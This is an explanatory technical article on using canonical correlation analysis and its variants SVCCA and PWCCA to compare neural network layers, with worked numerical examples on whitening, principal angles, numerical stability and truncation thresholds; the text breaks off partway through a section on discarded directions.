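# Canonical correlation analysis for comparing neural networks: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

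## Comparing two layers by their activations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that finds what two sets of measurements on the same items have in common. Hotelling introduced it in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936), using schoolchildren's test scores as one of the examples. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have also used it to compare neural networks. In that case the items are inputs, such as photographs, and the two sets of measurements are the responses of two layers. This work produced two variants, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), and a dispute about how much to trust their scores.

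A neural network consists of neurons stacked in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the last layer gives good answers. The training procedure does not specify what the layers in between should compute. We may therefore want to know whether two networks that perform equally well represent their inputs in the same way, or how early in training a layer reaches its final form. Answering either question requires a method for comparing two layers.

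### Why matching neurons one by one fails

The neurons in a layer have no meaningful order, so two layers can't be meaningfully compared by matching the first neuron of one with the first neuron of the other, and so on. If two neurons in a layer swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. When two networks are trained from separate random starting weights, neuron 7 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 7 in the other than any other neuron in that layer.

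Two networks trained on the same task can differ by more than the order of their neurons, so even the best pairing can leave many neurons without a close match. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, and all four ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy. To pair the neurons of two copies, they recorded every neuron's output over the same large set of photographs and measured how strongly each neuron in one copy correlated with each neuron in the other. In convolutional layers, which slide each filter across the whole image, they counted each filter as one neuron. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share without one was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, and 75% in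 the fifth.

One explanation is that the two networks hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons. Li and colleagues give the example that one network might use six neurons to describe faces where the other uses five, so the neurons could not all be paired. They tested this idea by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other. This worked in the first layer with about five neurons per prediction and in the second with two or three, which is evidence that those layers share information in a different arrangement. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor however many neurons they allowed, for reasons they said they did not fully understand.

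*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons had a counterpart, whether near the input or near the output. But its test was demanding. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), two groups of neurons match only if weighted sums of each group reproduce every neuron in the other to within a set tolerance.

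In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) used weighted sums over the whole layer instead of small groups of neurons. They trained two small networks on the same toy problem and plotted the most active neurons of each. The curves looked unrelated, but suitable weighted sums within each layer produced curves that nearly matched across the two networks, apart from a few flipped signs. In a larger image classifier, they found that 20 well-chosen weighted sums preserved more of the network's accuracy than 100 individual neurons did, and inferred that each sum was spread over five or more neurons on average. That figure is rough, since it comes from dividing 100 by 20, but it suggests that single neurons are the wrong unit of comparison.

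### The activation matrix and the subspace it spans

To compare two layers, we first record the activations of each in a matrix. For a layer with p1 neurons, running n inputs through the network gives an activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A second layer with p2 neurons, in the same network or another, gives a matrix Y from the same n inputs in the same order. The layers can have different numbers of neurons. Each column is centred by subtracting the neuron's average output, so negative entries are outputs below the average.

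Here is a very small layer, with two neurons and four photographs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, by day | 4 | 2 |
| Dog, by night | 2 | 4 |
| Cat, by day | −2 | −4 |
| Cat, by night | −4 | −2 |

Each column of the table is a neuron vector, which contains one neuron's activations on all n inputs. Each row is the whole layer's response to one input. The term "activation vector" can mean either, as Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) warn in a footnote in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. The SVCCA and PWCCA papers transpose the table, making neurons the rows, which changes only how the formulas look.

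Raghu and colleagues define a layer's representation as the subspace spanned by its neuron vectors, which contains every pattern over the inputs that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce. In the example, this is a plane in a four-dimensional space, with one dimension per photograph. The representation depends on the choice of inputs, so two layers that agree on these photographs may still differ on others.

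Suppose a layer in another network, X′, also has two neurons. One outputs 1, 1, −1, −1 on the four photographs, separating dogs from cats. The other outputs 1, −1, 1, −1, separating day from night. The day–night neuron's correlations with the two neurons of X are only 0.32 and −0.32, so a search for matches above 0.5 would find no counterpart for it. But half the difference between the two neurons of X reproduces it exactly, and a sixth of their sum reproduces the dog–cat neuron, so X and X′ span the same plane.

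### Covariance, principal components and the SVD

All three CCA methods start from covariance. The covariance of two centred neuron vectors is the average, over the inputs, of the product of the two neurons' outputs. It is large and positive when the outputs rise and fall together. For the two neurons of X, it is (4·2 + 2·4 + 2·4 + 4·2)/4 = 8. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, which is 10 for both neurons here. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. Some texts divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing covariance and variance, but this doesn't change the correlation.

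If we plot the four photographs as points, with neuron 1 on one axis and neuron 2 on the other, they form the corners of a long, narrow rectangle lying along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. Here it runs along the diagonal, weights both neurons equally and separates dogs from cats. It accounts for 18 of the 20 units of variance. The second principal component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. It separates day from night and accounts for the other 2 units, or 10%.

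Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds all the principal components at once. It factors the activation matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V holds the weights that combine the neurons into one component, and the matching column of U holds that component's pattern over the inputs, scaled to length 1. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values σ1, σ2, ..., in descending order, and σi²/n is the variance of the i-th component. One can also read the factorisation as a sum of simpler tables, one for each component:

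| Input | Dog–cat part | Day–night part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, by day | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 2 |
| Dog, by night | 3, 3 | −1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Cat, by day | −3, −3 | 1, −1 | −2, −4 |
| Cat, by night | −3, −3 | −1, 1 | −4, −2 |

Dropping the day–night part would leave a cruder table with 90% of the original variance. SVCCA prunes each layer in a similar way, with a stricter threshold, before comparing the layers.

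### What a similarity score ignores

If reordering the neurons changes nothing of interest, it should not change a similarity score either. Klabunde and colleagues call a score s invariant to a class of transformations if applying any of them to either activation matrix leaves s(X, Y) unchanged. An invariant score cannot distinguish a layer from its transformed version, so how much a score can detect depends on which transformations it ignores. Three classes matter for CCA, each wider than the one before.

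A permutation reorders the columns of X. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the points in the plot. It replaces X with XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and permutations are a special case. An orthogonal map can mix neurons together, but it preserves all distances and angles between inputs, so the rectangle of photographs keeps its shape and size.

An invertible linear map replaces X by XA, where A is any square matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch some directions and squash others, provided it flattens none completely. Hotelling gave the example of replacing a person's shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown with shoulder height and total height. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so both contain the same information. But an invertible linear map can change the distances between points. The layer X′ is X after such a map, which turns the rectangle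 into a square. In X the dog by day is three times as far from the cat by day as from the dog by night (8.5 against 2.8), while in X′ the two distances are equal.

CCA's correlations are invariant to every invertible linear map, so X and X′ are perfectly similar under CCA. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights can undo any such map. A separate section covers the arguments against it.

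Two scores that do not go so far serve later as points of comparison. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks, adds up the squared dot products between every neuron vector in X and every neuron vector in Y, then normalises the total to lie between 0 and 1:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

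Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal maps Q, which is the gap that remains after rotating one layer as close to the other as possible. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance both stay the same when an orthogonal map is applied to either layer. Linear CKA also stays the same when a layer is rescaled, but Procrustes distance does so only if the matrices are normalized first. For X and X′, linear CKA is 0.78 and the Procrustes distance is 0.46 after scaling each matrix to norm 1, so both measures are affected by the stretching, which does not affect CCA.

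### From schoolchildren to neural networks

Hotelling's paper studies relations between two sets of variables that "remain invariant under internal linear transformations of each set". This invariance suits its examples. The link between the winds at two places, for instance, should not depend on how the axes are drawn. In another example, 140 seventh-grade pupils had taken two reading tests and two arithmetic tests. The strongest correlation between a weighted sum of the reading scores and a weighted sum of the arithmetic scores was 0.39. The next strongest, between sums uncorrelated with the first pair, was 0.07, which was within sampling error of zero. Hotelling concluded that reading and arithmetic shared one mental factor and that the data gave no evidence of a second. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hotelling, Harold* also traces principal component analysis to his papers of 1933 and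 1936.

Neural network researchers adopted CCA from neighbouring fields. In *Improving Vector Space Word Representations Using Multilingual Correlation*, Faruqui and Dyer (2014) applied it to word embeddings, lists of numbers that encode how words are used. They paired English words with their German, French or Spanish translations and kept the directions in which the two languages' embeddings correlated most. On a standard test of word similarity, the English embeddings' agreement with human judgements rose from 0.47 to about 0.68, though embeddings from skip-gram, a newer method, gained little.

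A year later, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues used CCA in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* much as later work on deep networks would. They trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time, to reproduce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys, then compared the networks' neurons with recordings from the monkeys' motor cortex. The first ten canonical correlations averaged 0.74 for a network trained to favour simple solutions, and between 0.49 and 0.59 for four alternatives. One alternative was a random, untrained network, so an average of 0.5 is weak evidence of similarity, and a CCA score means little without such a baseline.

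Li and colleagues published their neuron-matching study the same year, 2015. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which compared subspaces instead of matching neurons and applied CCA to pairs of layers in deep networks. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues objected that a plain average of the correlations gives directions the network hardly uses the same weight as those it relies on, and they proposed PWCCA to fix this. The main critique came from Kornblith and colleagues in 2019. They argued that a score unchanged by every invertible linear map discards information that matters and becomes useless once a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. They proposed linear CKA instead.

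## How CCA finds maximally correlated directions

CCA begins with one weighted sum of the neurons in each layer and looks for the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Let w hold the weights for the neurons of X, and s the weights for the neurons of Y. Then Xw and Ys are columns of n numbers, one per input. Both have mean zero because the neuron vectors do, so their correlation is

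corr(Xw, Ys) = (Xw)ᵀ(Ys) / (‖Xw‖ · ‖Ys‖)

The largest possible correlation between the two weighted sums is the first canonical correlation, ρ1, and the sums that reach it are the first pair of canonical variables. Doubling every weight in w doesn't change the correlation, so the usual convention is to scale the weights so that each canonical variable has a variance of 1. Flipping every sign in w flips the sign of the correlation, so the maximum is never negative.

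Two layers may share more than one pattern over the inputs, so CCA looks for further pairs of sums. Each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same layer, because otherwise the search would return the first pair again. Among the pairs that meet this condition, CCA picks the one with the largest correlation. This gives ρ1 ≥ ρ2 ≥ ... and ends after min(p1, p2) pairs, when the smaller layer has no directions left.

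### Two small layers as a running example

The four photographs from the previous section (a dog and a cat, each by day and by night) are enough to follow the calculation by hand. We build two new layers from three patterns over the photographs:

- e1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 separates dogs from cats.
- e2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 separates day from night.
- e3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 is positive for the dog by day and the cat by night, and negative for the other two.

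Each pattern has length 1 and mean zero, and the three are at right angles to one another, so they are uncorrelated. From here on, layer X has the neurons 10·e1 and e2, and layer Y has the neurons 10·e1 and 0.6·e2 + 0.8·e3:

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, by day | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Dog, by night | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.7 |
| Cat, by day | −5 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.1 |
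| Cat, by night | −5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.1 |

Each layer has a strong dog–cat neuron, which is identical in both, and a weak second neuron, which is only partly correlated between them. CCA should therefore find one canonical correlation of 1 and another between 0 and 1.

### Solving the problem by whitening

The first step is to write the correlation in terms of covariances. Let C_X = XᵀX/n and C_Y = YᵀY/n be the covariance matrices within each layer, and C_XY = XᵀY/n the matrix of covariances between the neurons of one layer and those of the other. Then

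corr(Xw, Ys) = wᵀC_XY s / (√(wᵀC_X w) · √(sᵀC_Y s))

The denominator is harder to work with than the numerator because the variance of Xw depends on which neurons w draws on and how they correlate with one another. Whitening removes this dependence. It changes coordinates so that a layer has variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between its neurons. Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that the name comes from white noise, which has the same property. The matrix W_X, the inverse square root of C_X, whitens X. It leaves the directions of the principal components unchanged and divides each component by its standard deviation. The invertible linear map that turned a long rectangle of photographs into a square in the previous section was a whitening followed by a rotation.

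Now write w = W_X u and s = W_Y v, where u and v are the weights in the whitened coordinates. The variance of Xw becomes uᵀu, the variance of Ys becomes vᵀv, and the correlation simplifies to

corr(Xw, Ys) = uᵀMv / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖), with M = W_X C_XY W_Y

M is the whitened cross-covariance. What remains is to find two vectors of length 1 that make uᵀMv as large as possible, and the SVD of M does exactly this. Write M = UΛVᵀ, where u1, u2, ... are the columns of U, v1, v2, ... are the columns of V, and Λ contains the singular values in descending order. Call these ρ1, ρ2, and so on, since they will turn out to be the canonical correlations. For any u and v of length 1,

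uᵀMv = ρ1(uᵀu1)(vᵀv1) + ρ2(uᵀu2)(vᵀv2) + ...

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the products in brackets add up to at most 1. The whole sum is therefore at most ρ1, and it equals ρ1 when u = u1 and v = v1.

The later pairs come from the same decomposition. The covariance between two sums from layer X is the dot product of their u vectors, so a sum is uncorrelated with the first canonical variable when its u vector is orthogonal to u1. This condition removes the first term, and the largest remaining correlation is ρ2, at u2 and v2. The covariance between the i-th canonical variable of X and the j-th of Y is uᵢᵀMvⱼ, which is zero unless i = j, so each canonical variable correlates with its partner and with no other canonical variable in either layer.

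In the example, all the matrices are diagonal. In both X and Y, the first neuron has variance 25 and the second has variance 0.25. The covariance between the two first neurons is 25, and the covariance between the two second neurons is 0.15. The covariance between the first neuron of either layer and the second neuron of the other is zero. Whitening multiplies the first neuron of each layer by 1/5 and the second by 2. The diagonal entries of M are then 25/(5·5) = 1 and 0.15·2·2 = 0.6, so ρ1 = 1 and ρ2 = 0.6. The second pair of canonical variables is (1, −1, 1, −1) in X and (1.4, −1.4, −0.2, 0.2) in Y.

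Hotelling's original solution took a different route, with Lagrange multipliers, and arrived at an eigenvalue problem whose eigenvalues are the squares of the canonical correlations. Karakasis and Saad give a short version of it:

C_X⁻¹ C_XY C_Y⁻¹ C_XYᵀ w = ρ²w

The two routes give the same answers. The SVD is the usual choice in practice because it returns the correlations directly.

### Canonical correlations as cosines of angles

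CCA has an equivalent form that needs no covariance matrices. Let Q_X be a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis for the subspace spanned by layer X's neuron vectors, meaning that the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Let Q_Y be such a matrix for layer Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

This follows from the derivation above. One orthonormal basis for X is X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), the whitened layer with its columns scaled to length 1. If we build Q_X and Q_Y this way, the factors of n cancel and Q_XᵀQ_Y equals M. Any other orthonormal basis of the same subspace differs from this one by an orthogonal map, which does not change singular values, so we can use whichever basis is easiest to compute. A common choice is the QR factorisation, X = Q_X R_X, where R_X has only zeros below its diagonal. One way to compute it is to go through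 the neuron vectors in order, subtract from each its components along the basis vectors already found, and scale what is left to length 1.

In the example, Q_X has the columns e1 and e2, and Q_Y has the columns e1 and 0.6·e2 + 0.8·e3. The dot products of corresponding columns are again 1 and 0.6.

The correlation of two centred vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so finding the most correlated pair means finding the smallest angle. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the cosine of the smallest angle among vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on. These angles are called the principal angles between the subspaces. Karakasis and Saad point out that Hotelling's paper already contains this interpretation. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing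 angles between linear subspaces*, turned it into a practical method based on Q_XᵀQ_Y.

X and Y are two planes that intersect along the dog–cat pattern e1, where the angle is zero, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The planes are 53° apart, which gives a second canonical correlation of cos 53° = 0.6. In general, a canonical correlation of 1 means that the layers share a direction, and a canonical correlation of 0 means that some direction in the smaller layer is at right angles to everything in the other. The perfect match in this example was unavoidable because centred patterns over four inputs form a space of only three dimensions, where any two planes through the origin share a line. A later section discusses this effect of having few inputs.

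### Why an invertible linear map changes nothing

Suppose we replace X by XA, where A is invertible. Any weighted sum Xw of the old neurons is also a weighted sum of the new ones, because Xw = XA(A⁻¹w). Conversely, any weighted sum XAw of the new neurons is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights Aw. CCA therefore searches the same set of sums before and after the change and finds the same maximum correlations. The weights change from w to A⁻¹w, but the canonical variables can stay the same. The same argument applies to Y, and to both layers at once.

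Kornblith and colleagues prove that CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. If A is invertible, X and XA span the same subspace, so their orthonormal bases satisfy Q_XA = Q_X B for some square matrix B. Then BᵀB = BᵀQ_XᵀQ_X B = Q_XAᵀQ_XA = I, so B is orthogonal and Q_XAᵀQ_Y has the same singular values as Q_XᵀQ_Y. In the SVCCA paper, Raghu and colleagues claim invariance to all affine maps, which combine an invertible linear map with adding a constant to each neuron, but the algebra in their appendix covers only orthogonal maps. The claim is still correct, because centring removes the constants and the argument above covers invertible linear maps.

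We can check this by multiplying the second neuron of X by 10. Its variance rises from 0.25 to 25 and its covariance with the second neuron of Y rises from 0.15 to 1.5, while its whitening factor falls from 2 to 1/5. The second entry of M is 1.5·(1/5)·2 = 0.6, as before. The day–night pattern now accounts for half of the variance in X, up from 1%, but the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.6.

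Mixing the neurons doesn't change the canonical correlations either. If X consisted of the neurons 10·e1 + e2 and 10·e1 − e2, which correlate at 0.98 with each other, CCA would still give correlations of 1 and 0.6.

### From a list of correlations to one score

CCA returns a list of correlations, and most comparisons of networks reduce it to a single number. The two plain averages are

mean CCA = (ρ1 + ρ2 + ... + ρp)/p

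mean squared CCA = (ρ1² + ρ2² + ... + ρp²)/p

where p = min(p1, p2) is the size of the smaller layer. For X and Y, mean CCA is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and mean squared CCA is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Raghu and colleagues used the first average, after their truncation step, and Kornblith and colleagues reported both. Statisticians know the second as Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination, and its numerator, the sum of squares, as Pillai's trace.

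Mean squared CCA is the share of variance explained when we whiten the smaller layer and use linear regression to predict each of its neurons from the other layer. In the example, the neurons of Y explain all of the dog–cat pattern in X and 36% of the day–night pattern, so mean squared CCA is their average, 68%.

Mean CCA and mean squared CCA can disagree about which layers are more alike. Suppose one pair of layers has canonical correlations of 1 and 0, and another pair has 0.5 and 0.5. Mean CCA is 0.5 for both pairs. Mean squared CCA is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, because it is higher for a few strong correlations than for many moderate ones with the same mean. It never exceeds mean CCA, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 does not increase it. Scores from papers that use different averages are therefore not comparable.

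Both averages divide by the size of the smaller layer. If we delete the second neuron of X, the remaining neuron matches Y perfectly, so both averages rise to 1 even though Y contains a pattern that X now lacks. A score of 1 between layers of different sizes therefore means that the larger layer's subspace contains the smaller one's, and it may contain much more.

Klabunde and colleagues list two other ways to summarize the canonical correlations, Wilks's lambda and the Lawley–Hotelling trace, which are classical statistics that researchers have not applied to network representations. If the activations of both layers were jointly Gaussian, the canonical correlations would also determine their mutual information, a measure of how much one layer's activations reveal about the other's, through the formula −½ Σ log(1 − ρi²). But a single perfect correlation makes the mutual information infinite,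 so it would be an impractical score for layers that overlap. The averages stay between 0 and 1, but they weight all the correlations equally, and PWCCA replaces these equal weights.

### Directions with almost no variance

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation. When a component has almost no variance, this multiplies the component and any error in it by a very large number.

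Shrinking the second neuron of X from e2 to 0.01·e2 leaves ρ2 at 0.6, as the invariance proof requires. Adding a disturbance of 0.01·e3 to the shrunken neuron then raises ρ2 to 0.99. The disturbance is only a thousandth as long as the first neuron vector, but it is as long as the shrunken neuron, so it turns that neuron's direction by 45°. A disturbance of the same size with the opposite sign would have lowered ρ2 to 0.14. If the neuron had kept its original size, the first disturbance would have raised ρ2 only from 0.60 to 0.61.

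The condition number κ of a matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, measures this sensitivity. It is 10 for the original X and 1,000 for the shrunken one. Björck and Golub showed that if X and Y contain small relative errors εX and εY, the principal angles can move by up to about √2·(εX·κ(X) + εY·κ(Y)) radians. An error of 0.1% is harmless when κ is 10, but when κ is 1,000 the bound exceeds one radian, which is too loose to be useful.

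Such errors can come from rounding in the computer or from noise in the activations themselves. Rounding is the easier problem. A neuron with small activations causes little trouble, since computers store small numbers with the same relative precision as large ones. Björck and Golub note that rescaling a column changes the condition number but not the subspace, and recommend judging the condition number after scaling all columns to equal length. Neurons that nearly duplicate one another cause more trouble, because rescaling doesn't make them any less similar.

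The neurons 10·e1 + 0.001·e2 and 10·e1 − 0.001·e2 have activations such as 5.0005 and 4.9995. Standard 32-bit numbers store these precisely enough to preserve the day–night difference to within 0.05%. But the entries of XᵀX are 100.000001 and 99.999999, and 32-bit numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so all four entries round to 100. The rounded matrix has no inverse and no longer contains the day–night pattern. For this reason, Björck and Golub avoided covariance matrices and worked from orthonormal bases of the activations. They tested their method on matrices with increasingly similar columns. When they computed the bases by Householder's method, a standard form of QR factorisation, the largest error in any cosine grew from 0.00000005 with 5 columns to 0.00008 with 17. Even the larger error would not show up in a CCA score given to two decimal places.

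Noise is harder to deal with, because better arithmetic does not help. In the example with the disturbance, 0.99 is the correct canonical correlation for the given matrices, even if the disturbance came from chance in training or in the choice of photographs.

In the extreme case, a direction has no variance. This happens when a neuron gives the same output on every input, when one neuron is an exact weighted sum of others, or when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the whitening formula cannot be used. The formula requires both covariance matrices to be positive definite, so that every direction has some variance. *SCoCCA* (2026), which uses CCA to split multimodal representations into concepts, states this assumption explicitly. Orthonormal bases of the subspaces still exist without it, but Björck and Golub call the problem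 "not well posed" because an arbitrarily small change in the activations can add a dimension to the subspace.

One remedy is ridge CCA, which adds a constant to the variance of every direction so that whitening never divides by a number close to zero. Adding 1 to the diagonals of XᵀX and YᵀY in the running example changes the singular values from 1 and 0.6 to 0.99 and 0.30. The weak direction now counts for less, but the values are no longer correlations, and they depend on scale. For example, multiplying the second neuron of X by 10 raises the 0.30 to 0.42. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, increasing the constant moves the score from mean squared CCA towards linear CKA. They advise against ridge CCA for exploring networks because the user has to choose the constant, and that choice makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

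Björck and Golub proposed another remedy for layers with missing or nearly missing directions. They compute the SVD of each matrix, discard the smallest singular values up to a chosen tolerance, and find the angles between the remaining subspaces. SVCCA discards small singular values in the same way for neural networks, with a threshold based on variance.

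## How SVCCA removes low-variance directions first

Raghu and colleagues put a truncation step in front of CCA. Their method, SVCCA, has four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of each centred activation matrix, X = U_XΣ_XV_Xᵀ and Y = U_YΣ_YV_Yᵀ.
2. In each layer, keep the smallest number of top principal components that explains 99% of the variance. Call these numbers k_X and k_Y.
3. Run CCA on the two reduced layers.
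4. Average the canonical correlations.

SVCCA uses the singular values only to choose which components to keep. The columns of U_X and U_Y are orthonormal, so the canonical correlations in step 3 are the singular values of AᵀB, where A holds the first k_X columns of U_X and B the first k_Y columns of U_Y. A retained component with 50% of a layer's variance therefore counts the same as one with 0.5%.

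For the average in step 4, Raghu and colleagues divide the sum of the correlations by the size of the smaller layer, but they don't specify whether they mean its size before or after truncation. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which applies SVCCA to language models, divides by the smaller of k_X and k_Y, the sizes after truncation. This is the sensible reading, because dividing by the original size can lower the score of a perfect match. If two layers have two neurons each, and each layer keeps one direction, dividing by two would give a score of 0.5 instead of 1 when those directions match perfectly.

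### Why drop directions at all

Raghu and colleagues argue that many low-variance directions in neural networks "are primarily noise", and that CCA doesn't measure how much a direction matters to its layer. They illustrate this with three imaginary layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, 50 of which align perfectly with A. The other 150 are noise in B, but in C they are useful directions that A lacks. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 for both pairs, even though A represents B well and misses most of C.

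If the noise in B has low variance, the SVD keeps about 50 directions of B and all 200 of C. Truncation therefore distinguishes the two cases, but only by the number of directions kept. The SVCCA score is still 1 for both pairs because it averages over the 50 dimensions of the smaller layer. This is a good reason to report k_X and k_Y, the numbers of directions kept, alongside the score.

Removing low-variance directions changes the similarity score when both layers contain noise. Suppose two 200-neuron layers share 50 directions, and each also has 150 weak noise directions unrelated to the other layer. With plenty of inputs, mean CCA is about 50/200 = 0.25. SVCCA gives 1 because it removes the noise directions before comparing the layers.

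notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of the tutorial that accompanies the SVCCA code, gives a similar example. It compares the second hidden layers, of 500 neurons each, in two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over 10,000 test images, the mean CCA score is 0.41. Keeping only the top 20 principal components of each layer raises it to 0.73. For random numbers, the same truncation lowers the score from 0.19 to 0.04, so it also widens the gap between real layers and random data.

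The tutorial also averages the 20 largest canonical correlations of the full layers, which gives 0.96. This is higher than 0.73 because CCA finds the best matches across all 500 dimensions, and the directions of highest variance were not the ones that matched best. However, the random baseline for this average is 0.41, so part of the higher score comes from selecting only the largest correlations.

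Kornblith and colleagues give numerical stability as another reason to truncate, and note that earlier work had already run CCA on truncated SVDs. In the earlier example of the shrunken neuron, a tiny disturbance raised ρ2 from 0.6 to 0.99. SVCCA discards that neuron's direction with or without the disturbance, so its score stays at 1.

### What counts as 99%

The SVCCA paper is inconsistent about its own threshold. The text speaks of 99% of the variance, but the formula in the appendix keeps the smallest number k of directions for which

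σ1 + ... + σk ≥ 0.99 · (σ1 + σ2 + ... )

These are singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. A rule that matched the text would be

σ1² + ... + σk² ≥ 0.99 · (σ1² + σ2² + ... )

In the running example, the choice of rule changes the score. Each layer has a strong dog–cat neuron and a weak second neuron, with singular values of 10 and 1. Under the squared rule, the dog–cat direction accounts for 100/101 = 99.01% of the total, just above the 99% threshold. SVCCA keeps only that direction in each layer, and because the two directions are identical, the score is 1. Under the unsquared rule, the same direction accounts for only 10/11 = 90.9%, so SVCCA keeps both directions and returns the plain mean CCA, 0.8.

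The unsquared rule never keeps fewer directions than the squared one, because squaring the singular values increases the largest values' share of the total. In a layer with two directions, the unsquared rule drops the weaker one only if it carries about 0.01% of the variance or less, while the squared rule drops it at 1% or less.

The unsquared formula also appears outside that appendix. The tutorial's code uses unsquared singular values to compute a "fraction of variance" of 0.508 for the top 20 directions of the MNIST layer. The true share of variance must be higher. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) repeats the unsquared formula and likewise describes it as keeping 0.99 of the variance. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes its setting as keeping enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance, which ordinarily means squaring the singular values.

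Other researchers choose the number of directions to keep themselves. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) treats this number as a parameter the user sets. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) defines SVCCA with a 99% threshold but reports scores for 10 dimensions.

The official code adds another variation. Its main script computes CCA between two networks, according to Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and the tutorial performs the SVD separately before calling it. Skipping the SVD gives a different measure, as in *The Geometry of Updates* (2026). Its experiments use the official implementation, which removes only directions with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, and then average the canonical correlations "up to the default truncation threshold 0.98". The tutorial explains that this threshold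 keeps the largest canonical correlations until they make up 98% of the total. It drops directions that correlate weakly between the layers, regardless of their variance, so it can only raise the average. An SVCCA score is hard to interpret unless its authors state which of these rules they used.

### Truncation makes the score depend on scale

Plain CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map, but such a map can change which directions carry the most variance, and therefore which ones SVCCA keeps. Kornblith and colleagues state that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the retained subspace stays the same.

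We can see the effect by multiplying the second neuron of both X and Y by the same factor. The canonical correlations of the full layers are 1 and 0.6 in every row of this table:

| Factor | Singular values | SVCCA, squared rule | SVCCA, unsquared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10, 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100, 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000, 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

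When the second neuron is weak, SVCCA keeps only the dog–cat direction and gives a score of 1. When the two neurons are of similar strength, it keeps both directions and gives 0.8. When the second neuron dominates, SVCCA drops the dog–cat direction, on which the layers agree perfectly, and gives 0.6.

The change can also be abrupt. In the original example, the dog–cat direction's share of the variance exceeds the squared threshold by only 0.01 percentage points. If we shrink the dog–cat neuron by 1% in both layers, that share falls to 98.99%, so SVCCA keeps the second direction too, and the score drops from 1 to 0.8.

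SVCCA keeps some of CCA's invariance. An orthogonal map turns X into XQ = UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ, which has the same U and the same singular values, so the truncation and the score don't change. Rescaling a whole layer by one factor multiplies all its singular values equally, so their shares of the total don't change.

In realistic layers the loss of invariance is often small. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each neuron separately. Plain CCA gives a perfect score between such a layer and the one before it. Raghu and colleagues found that SVCCA scores between the two were nearly perfect but slightly reduced, which they attributed to a change in the directions that make up 99% of the variance. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled each neuron in synthetic layers by its own factor. Mean CCA between the original and rescaled layers was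 1 up to rounding, while SVCCA gave 0.97 to 0.99.

It is less clear whether this dependence on scale is a defect. If a direction's variance reflects its role in the network, a similarity score should take it into account. But SVCCA does so awkwardly, using variance only to decide whether to keep each direction and ignoring differences in variance among those it keeps.

### Do the discarded directions matter?

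The argument for truncation depends on the claim that a layer needs only a few of its directions. Raghu and colleagues tested a version of this claim on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two convolutional networks from different random starts and used SVCCA to find the directions that corresponding layers shared. Then they projected one network's layer onto the top k of these directions, passed the result to the rest of the network without retraining, and measured accuracy.

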